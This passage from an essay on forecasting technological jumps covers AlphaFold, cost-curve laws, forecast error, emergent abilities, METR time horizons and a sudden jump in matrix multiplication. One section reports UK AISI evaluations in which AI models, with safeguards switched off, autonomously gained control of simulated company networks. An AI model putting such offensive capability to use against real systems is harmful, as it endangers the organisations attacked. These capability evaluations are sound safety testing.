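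The line on his graph was more accurate than his private forecast. The date it gave for a score of 85 on hard targets was two years too late, while his date for the finer accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached at the same time was perhaps eight years too late. Part of the gap arises because the line was about overall shape and his forecast was about detail. But he had also discounted the line because it would need a conceptual breakthrough, which then happened. This is a point in favour of the trend version, which lets an author assume that inventions will keep arriving without having to name them.

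However, the line depended heavily on when he drew it. In 2012 the trend was flat and gave no date for a solution. In 2016 it pointed to the mid-2020s, and only DeepMind's arrival in 2018 moved the date to 2022. AlQuraishi also gave a general reason why dates are hard to predict for this kind of problem. In engineering, competent people know what steps remain, but before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew how to solve the problem, and finding out might have taken a year, a decade or a century.

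How much two years matters depends on who is planning. A drug company preparing for the late 2020s would have lost little by relying on AlQuraishi's extrapolation. A research group starting a four-year project on single proteins in 2019 would have found its problem largely solved halfway through. AlQuraishi, whose own research was partly obsolete, wrote that people in the field would have to change direction at once. For him it was plainly a jump. I think scenario writers can most fairly say that extrapolation predicted the result correctly but missed how suddenly it would come.

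### What did not jump, and what came next

Most proteins work in groups, but AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 covered only single chains. Predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved little that year. AlQuraishi predicted that going from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected the new methods to extend to complexes.

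They were right. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* describes how, in the 18 months after the 2020 contest, researchers got AlphaFold 2 to model some complexes by feeding it several sequences joined together, and DeepMind trained a version directly on complexes. Accuracy on complexes then rose enormously in the 2022 round. An author who followed this work could have included the second jump in a scenario about a year before it happened, under either the parts or the method version.

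Progress has been slower since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement on single proteins between 2022 and 2024, probably because predictions already matched experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions of complexes improved a little, though the complexes tested may have been easier. More than 30% of the complexes remained very difficult, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they attack, and each group got only about a quarter of these right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Evolutionary data help little with antibody complexes, because an antibody and the molecule it attacks have no long shared history of matching mutations.

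Deep learning also did no better than traditional methods on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into shapes of its own. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that far fewer RNA structures were available for training. A scenario in which the 2020 success soon extended to all of structural biology would have been wrong about RNA for at least four years.

For its 2026 round, CASP (2026) focused on the areas where deep learning had disappointed, including antibodies, RNA and proteins that change shape. The results came out in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several existing prediction programs in parallel and picks the best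 result. Because first places only rank the team against its rivals, they don't show whether accuracy on antibodies has started to climb as it did for single proteins in 2020.

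## How accurate trend extrapolation has been for technology

Nuclear weapons, the aeroplane and AlphaFold 2 are famous partly because they arrived suddenly, so they are poor evidence of how often trend extrapolation works. Researchers have also tested it on dozens of more ordinary technologies, from transistors to beer, mostly by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past year and comparing it with what happened. Extrapolation does fairly well in these tests, which gives some support to the trend version of the "no vaporware" rule. But nearly all of the tests concern the cost of things people already knew how to make.

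### Rival laws of falling cost

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. The simplest is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The other four formulas use annual production, a time lag or a mixture of variables.

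Forecasts from Wright's law were the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast.

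The two laws performed similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years, and both laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared the laws again on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it was given the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

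The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. If total production in the example began doubling every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 20% every three years. An author following the trend version would have to choose between them. Nagy and colleagues' data give little help with that choice because they include too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth.

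### How wrong a forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far off forecasts of a technology's cost are likely to be by treating the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The effect of each shock persists, so after a bad year, progress resumes at the usual rate but from a higher cost than expected.

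The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years, then continues it for t years. Errors come from two places. The t future shocks have a combined variance of K²t. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, it adds K²t²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore about

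K²(t + t²/m).

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15. With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/10) = 0.45. The standard deviation is √0.45, or about 0.67 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^0.67, or about two. The true cost therefore has roughly a two in three chance of being between half and double the forecast. Even a forecaster who knew the drift perfectly would typically be off by a factor of 1.6.

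To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of cost data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The main reason seems to be that shocks are related from year to year, so a good year tends to follow another good year. Their correction for this raises the typical error in the solar example from a factor of two to about 2.4.

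They also found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more history, from four years up to sixteen. If rates of progress often changed permanently, older data would be misleading and the errors should stop shrinking. Some trends did break, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. There was also little sign of the extreme errors that large jumps would cause.

The formula shows which jumps a careful extrapolation already allows for. Solar panels were getting about 10% cheaper each year, so ten years of progress is about 1.0 on the logarithmic scale. Under the corrected formula, panels have roughly a 13% chance of being at least ten years ahead of the forecast after a decade, mostly through a build-up of small surprises. A lead of a hundred years would be about eleven standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the formula. An author who draws only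 the central line leaves out both the chance of a ten-year lead and the near impossibility of a hundred-year one.

A forecast can also be badly wrong about a technology's cost in a given year but fairly close on when it reaches a given cost. Farmer and Lafond put K for DNA sequencing at 0.83, so the uncorrected formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of about 40. But sequencing costs were falling so fast that this error equals only a little over four years of progress. Solar panel costs fell more slowly, so an error of a factor of two equals nearly seven years. This matters for AI scenarios because their writers often care more about when a system arrives than about exactly how good it is in a given year.

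### Trends, experts and energy models

Scenario writers often ask experts instead of extrapolating a trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies, checking forecasts made from various past years against costs in 2019. Models using Moore's and Wright's laws came closer to the actual costs than the experts did, and their ranges included those costs more often. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

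However, every method underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found in their larger sample that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. Results from six technologies in one industry aren't enough to show that trend forecasts are generally too cautious.

Experts have greatly overestimated some technology costs and greatly underestimated others. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind costs fell far faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower in 2020 than in 2015. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

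The most recent assessment, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), covers solar and wind power. It reports that trend forecasts have done well so far, with costs typically staying within the forecasts' 95% ranges. Large computer models of energy, the economy and the climate did much worse and substantially overestimated the cost of renewables.

Those models have improved, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that 85% of about 570 scenarios from them, collected by the UN climate panel, still had solar costs in 2040 above the median of the trend forecast. Several had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. The main cause seems to be old data, since most of the scenarios came close to the trend forecast when Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs. A scenario author can therefore continue a trend at the right rate and still be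 years behind because the last data point is out of date.

A trend can slow without any unexpected event, as it has for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen. A plausible reason is that bigger turbines produce cheaper power but are harder to put up. For solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and wind about $43, and they expect wind never to fall much below $35.

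Suppose turbines make up half the cost of a wind farm and get 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs stay the same. The total cost then falls by 2% in the first year. A forecaster who extends that 2% annual decline for fifty years would predict a 64% fall, but the total would fall by only 44%. The forecaster could avoid this error by projecting turbine costs and other costs separately.

Young technologies are harder to forecast because they may have no trend to extrapolate. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), found that equally defensible models can give very different cost forecasts even when they assume the same rate of learning. Experts seem to be better at describing a technology than at guessing its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* suggests asking them how complex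 a design is and how much it needs customising, then applying the rates at which similar technologies got cheaper. The ranges from this method overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100% in an earlier check on solar and wind technologies.

### Forecasts of what people will build

An author can't use a cost curve to predict which new devices will exist, which is what the parts version of the rule is about. The most encouraging evidence on predicting new devices comes from military technology. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from uncrewed systems to electronic warfare, and judged their accuracy to be quite high. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or better,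 depending on what counts as accurate.

The slow pace of military development may explain much of this success. Kott writes in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that a major programme commonly takes about two decades to go from a concept to a system in service, after ten or more years of basic science. Many of the weapons of 2020 must therefore have been in development, or at least in a laboratory, when the forecasters were writing.

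A broader set of forecasts did worse. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, and the share varied widely between fields. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since most "very likely" innovations should have appeared by then.

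Scores like these are hard to interpret. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that they offered little of value. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser thinks the reviews of military forecasts and of Kahn and Wiener's list have many of these problems. For example, a score of 76% would be impressive for predicting surprising inventions but poor for safe bets, such as that missiles would become more accurate. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the score is closer to impressive or poor.

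### What the tests leave out

The cost studies have survivorship bias because they include only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, with no gaps. This leaves out technologies that failed in the laboratory, like most of the devices an anchored scenario could include. The bias also affects the start of each record. A new technology may be a huge jump over whatever people used before, but its cost curve begins after that jump.

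Farmer and Lafond later narrowed the sample further, dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because they weren't clearly getting cheaper over the whole period. The 13 included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Dropping them may not have made extrapolation look more accurate than it is, since cane sugar was among the 13 and had been one of the easiest technologies to forecast in the earlier study. But the tests don't measure how well forecasters would do if they first had to pick the technologies that would get cheaper.

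The sample is also an odd fit for questions about AI. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals, many of them from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four were computer hardware or electronics. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warned that it came from cost curves already in the literature and was not representative.

The most important limitation is that the tests measure the cost of a fixed unit, such as a kilogram of plastic or a watt of solar capacity. Nagy and colleagues excluded technologies whose unit changed during the period. This makes the figures comparable, but it leaves out progress that consists of doing something new. The price curve for conventional explosives could have been smooth through 1945, when the atomic bomb was first used. Similarly, a scenario author can't tell from a steady fall in the price of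 computation when a program will first be able to do a scientist's job.

Tests on performance are rarer, and the results are mixed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in computer processors from 1970 to 2014. All the figures up to 2018 fell within the forecast ranges. The test was fairly easy, since it covered only four years of one of the steadiest trends in technology.

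The electronic components that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied were much harder to predict. They made 2,393 yearly forecasts, covering 2005 to 2023, of whether the best products would improve by more than about 26%. Improvements that large occurred in 262 cases (11%). The model with added market indicators was badly overconfident. When it put the chance of such an improvement at 30 to 40%, one followed only 10% of the time.

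M'Hamdi and Jeong's simpler model, which used only the past record, had almost no success at predicting timing. They scored it by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for an advance, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.0980. Forecasting the average rate of 11% every time would have scored 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. That would have required knowing the average rate beforehand, but nothing about any particular component. A scenario author may be able to say how often advances of this kind happen, but not when the next one will come.

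### When it pays to allow for jumps

Even if nobody can say when a jump will come, a forecaster can still give it a probability. Suppose one forecaster always gives a jump a 10% chance and another always gives it 1%. They are commonly compared using the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

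| Outcome | Score for saying 10% | Score for saying 1% | Advantage of saying 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump | ln 0.10 = −2.303 | ln 0.01 = −4.605 | +2.303 |
| No jump | ln 0.90 = −0.105 | ln 0.99 = −0.010 | −0.095 |

The forecaster who says 10% scores 2.303 higher than the other when a jump happens and 0.095 lower when one doesn't. If jumps happen in a fraction q of cases, their average scores are equal when 2.303q = 0.095(1 − q), or q ≈ 0.04, so saying 10% earns the better average score only if jumps happen in more than about 4% of cases.

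By AI Impacts' count, an average trend has roughly a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a decade, so for any single trend, a forecast of 1% should do better than one of 10%. But if a scenario depends on five independent trends of this kind, the chance that at least one jumps is nearly 5%, and 10% becomes the better forecast. The right forecast also depends on the definition of a jump, since the 26% improvements in electronic components were far too common for a forecast of 1%.

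Saying 0% is much riskier than either. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single jump would ruin the forecaster's average forever.

A better average score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a jump in each of 100 cases, another gives 1%, and jumps occur in three. The 1% forecaster has the better score. Preparing for a jump costs $1 million per case and prevents all the damage, while an unprepared planner loses $50 million when a jump occurs. A planner who believes the 10% forecast expects to lose $5 million per case without preparing, so they prepare every time and spend $100 million in total. A planner who believes the 1% forecast expects to lose only $0.5 million per case, so they never prepare and lose $150 million in the three jumps.

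The forecast with the worse score led to the smaller loss because it erred in the cheaper direction. If each jump had cost $20 million instead, both planners would have made the same choices, but the one who never prepared would have lost $60 million and the other would still have spent $100 million.

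## Steady trends and sudden abilities in AI models

Many measures of AI performance improve smoothly from one model to the next, but particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. Both can happen together because a long task succeeds only if many smaller steps succeed.

### How small gains add up

Suppose an AI system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If its chance of success is p at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is p⁵⁰. That is about 8% when p is 95%, 61% when p is 99%, and 95% when p is 99.9%. Tests of whole tasks would therefore show the system going from mostly failing to almost always succeeding, even though its success rate on single steps rose by less than five percentage points.

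This is a threshold effect, like the one that let aeroplanes suddenly beat ocean liners, but the arithmetic alone doesn't make the change very fast. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every four months.

| Months | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 12 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 16 | 0.625% | 73% |

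In this case, models take more than a year to go from almost always failing to being fairly reliable, so a company that tests a new model every few months would notice the improvement while it was still under way.

The change is much sharper if the system can detect a failed step and try again. Suppose it gets ten tries at each step, and each try succeeds with probability q. It then completes all 50 steps with probability (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)⁵⁰, which is 0.3% when q is 20%, 24% when q is 30%, and 95% when q is 50%. A new model that raises q from 20% to 50% could turn a task that no AI had finished into one it nearly always finishes.

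The steps in a real task are not equally hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attempts in ten. It may have been unlucky, since at that rate it would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. But it may also have kept getting stuck at the same few hard steps, and then its success rate on the other steps would be a poor guide to when a model will finish.

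### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right on one set of arithmetic problems until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, after which scores rose sharply. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

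Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced the jumps. An arithmetic answer usually counts only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from about 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests came from two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

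That explains where many of the jumps came from, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with four digits right out of five. Wei and colleagues had themselves pointed out that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement. A forecaster needs to choose a smooth measure in advance and know the level at which the ability will appear, which has proved much harder than smoothing the curve afterwards.

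One way to predict a sudden ability is to give a small model extra training on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes the ability appear in weaker models. They used the results to predict when it would appear without the extra training, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computation. The computation used in the largest training runs was then growing roughly fourfold a year.

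Research in 2025 gave less support for extrapolating from test scores alone. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results and found that scores on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the pattern.

The multi-step calculation is also too simple. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Small gains in single-step accuracy did let models complete much longer tasks, as the formula implies. But the error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A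 change in how models work can therefore lengthen the tasks they finish by much more than their single-step accuracy would suggest.

### Whether the trends have bent

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

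GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that its average success rate was about 50% on tasks that take a person that long. Results on individual tasks varied widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon, which averages over many tasks, can rise smoothly even if models go fairly quickly from never doing each task to always doing it.

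The horizon has been growing faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might cause a jump that year, but he saw no very large ones. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time in the November update is about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person a working week. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold at the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

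The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the spread between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts together and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

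This uncertainty limits how small a jump anyone can detect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the best measured horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At 131 days per doubling, that gain should have taken a little over five months, which put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of the trend. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of nearly 16 months of progress at the same rate. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say in their title that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

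The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of tests. Epoch assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, then estimates both from published scores. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that the top score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year since then. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra came a little over a year after GPT-5, so its 16-point gain suggests that the faster pace has roughly held.

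But an index point has no meaning outside the index. Stretching the top of the scale could make a straight line curve upwards without changing the order of any two models. The index also averages over different abilities. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

On these measures, the trends have steepened, though without an obvious leap. It is less clear how far they apply to ordinary work. METR's November update also included tasks requiring judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). None of the six models tried on real tasks at Epoch met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's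 index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam also found that the gap was widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would imply. A scenario author therefore can't account for the gap just by moving the METR curve back a year and a half. An author who uses the trend version of the "no vaporware" rule has to choose between two measured trends that differ for the same models.

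### From no successes to no failures

The clearest sudden change in 2026 was in cybersecurity. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then passed the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI described the two models' results as jumps.

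Mythos Preview had been the first to finish the weakly defended network, so AISI spent five months on a much harder one called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and AISI chose not to plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

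AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

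*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from AISI's technical report that made the test easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual today. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, and if so, the error doesn't explain why only the newer models got in.

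GPT-6 Astra is four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, or about three months of progress at 15 points a year. Its eleven successes in a row suggest a much larger jump on this task. If its true success rate were below about 76%, it would have a streak like that less than 5% of the time. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded 5% of the time. If the task had 50 equal steps and no second chances, going from 5% to 76% would mean cutting the error rate per step more than tenfold, which would take over a year even if errors halved every four months.

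Retrying probably explains more of the jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large but partial gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber challenges graded by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. Such gains on single problems could turn constant failure into constant success on a network where the model can keep trying for many hours. But retrying can't be the whole explanation if AISI is right that the models did something new. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

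Nobody can say how many years ahead of trend this was, because no model had attempted Zero Energy before. A difficult test like this one also makes progress look sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded in some runs if AISI had built a slightly easier network, and GPT-6 Astra might have failed in some if the network had been slightly harder.

### A thousand years of progress in mathematics

The other case, matrix multiplication, has a long numerical record. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications by the method taught in school. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

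By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.3755. Mathematicians took another 34 years to lower it to 2.3713. In late September 2026, OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included a bound below 2.258, and on 2 October the company released a proof of 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how several mathematicians then proved the bound in their own ways and extended it. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result for specialists that month. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier reports that OpenAI says it also formalised this result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each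 step of a proof.

Between 1990 and 2024 the record fell by about 0.00012 a year. At that rate, the drop of 0.1213 from 2.3713 to 2.25 would have taken about 1,000 years, but it took two. By AI Impacts' formula, the jump was equal to nearly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

The figure depends heavily on where the trend starts. From Strassen's method in 1969 to 2024, the record fell by about 0.008 a year on average. At that rate, the new result would have taken about 15 years, which makes the jump only 13 years. But almost all of that earlier progress had come by 1990, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had good reason to use the slower rate since then. If progress since 1990 is instead measured as the percentage change in the record's distance from 2, the jump is about 1,200 years. For the lower limit, the jump is infinite, because nobody had proved that the exponent was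 above 2 and the past rate of progress was therefore zero.

A thousand years' worth of progress in the exponent reduces the amount of computation by much less than that figure suggests. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is only about five times smaller than n^2.3713, even ignoring the enormous overheads of the record-setting methods. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

This example also drew attention only after the exponent had jumped. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, so someone watching a thousand mathematical records would expect about one such jump a year even at the historical rate. A fair test would list open problems in advance and count how many AI solved. But the choice of a lucky example is unlikely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI's October releases also included results on well-known problems in other areas of mathematics.

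The record after the jump would also mislead a forecaster. Grace's rule of thumb was to expect more fast progress after a jump, which worked between late September and 2 October. But OpenAI's November proof puts the limit at 9/4, so the record cannot fall further.

### Which versions of the rule allowed these results

Neither result breaks the parts version of the rule. An AI agent had broken into a weaker simulated network by April 2026, seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened one. DeepMind's AlphaTensor program found faster ways to multiply small matrices in 2022, four years before the proof of 9/4, although it didn't lower the exponent.

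The method version probably allows both results too. Reasoning models, which developers train partly by rewarding correct answers, appeared in late 2024. AISI sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's proofs probably also came from a large model trained in the usual way. If so, an author could have put either result in a scenario about two years ahead by assuming that developers would push the same methods further. The mathematics was also partly familiar, because the proof of the upper bound used a theory that Strassen had developed decades earlier. But an author who followed expert opinion would probably have had the AI prove that the exponent was 2.

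The trend version fails in both cases, but for different reasons. Extending the record since 1990 would have predicted an exponent of 2.25 in about the year 3020. For Zero Energy, there was no record to extend. The trend in cyber task lengths did give a reason to expect stronger attacks soon, but nobody knew what task length corresponded to breaking into a hardened network, so the trend couldn't be used to predict when that would happen.

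The trend in AI's mathematical ability would have been a better guide to the mathematics, just as aeroplanes were a better guide than liners to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But unlike the width of the Atlantic, the difficulty of finding the exponent of matrix multiplication was unknown, so an author watching AI systems get better at mathematics in 2025 could not tell what benchmark score would be enough to find it.

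## How AI forecasts and scenarios have fared

Since 2021, most people who made numerical forecasts of AI's abilities have guessed too low. They have made larger errors, in both directions, about how companies, governments and the public would respond to AI. Some forecasters, including several heads of AI companies, have been much too optimistic about AI itself.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The reader judged 7 of the 9 claims about 2022 right, compared with 7 of the 16 about 2024. The reader spent about an hour on the grading, mostly went by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's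 co-authors on *AI 2027*.

Some of the best predictions extended a measured trend. Kokotajlo used Cotra's work on the growth of AI models to correctly predict that training runs would cost more than $100 million by 2023 and that companies would earn the money back within about a year.

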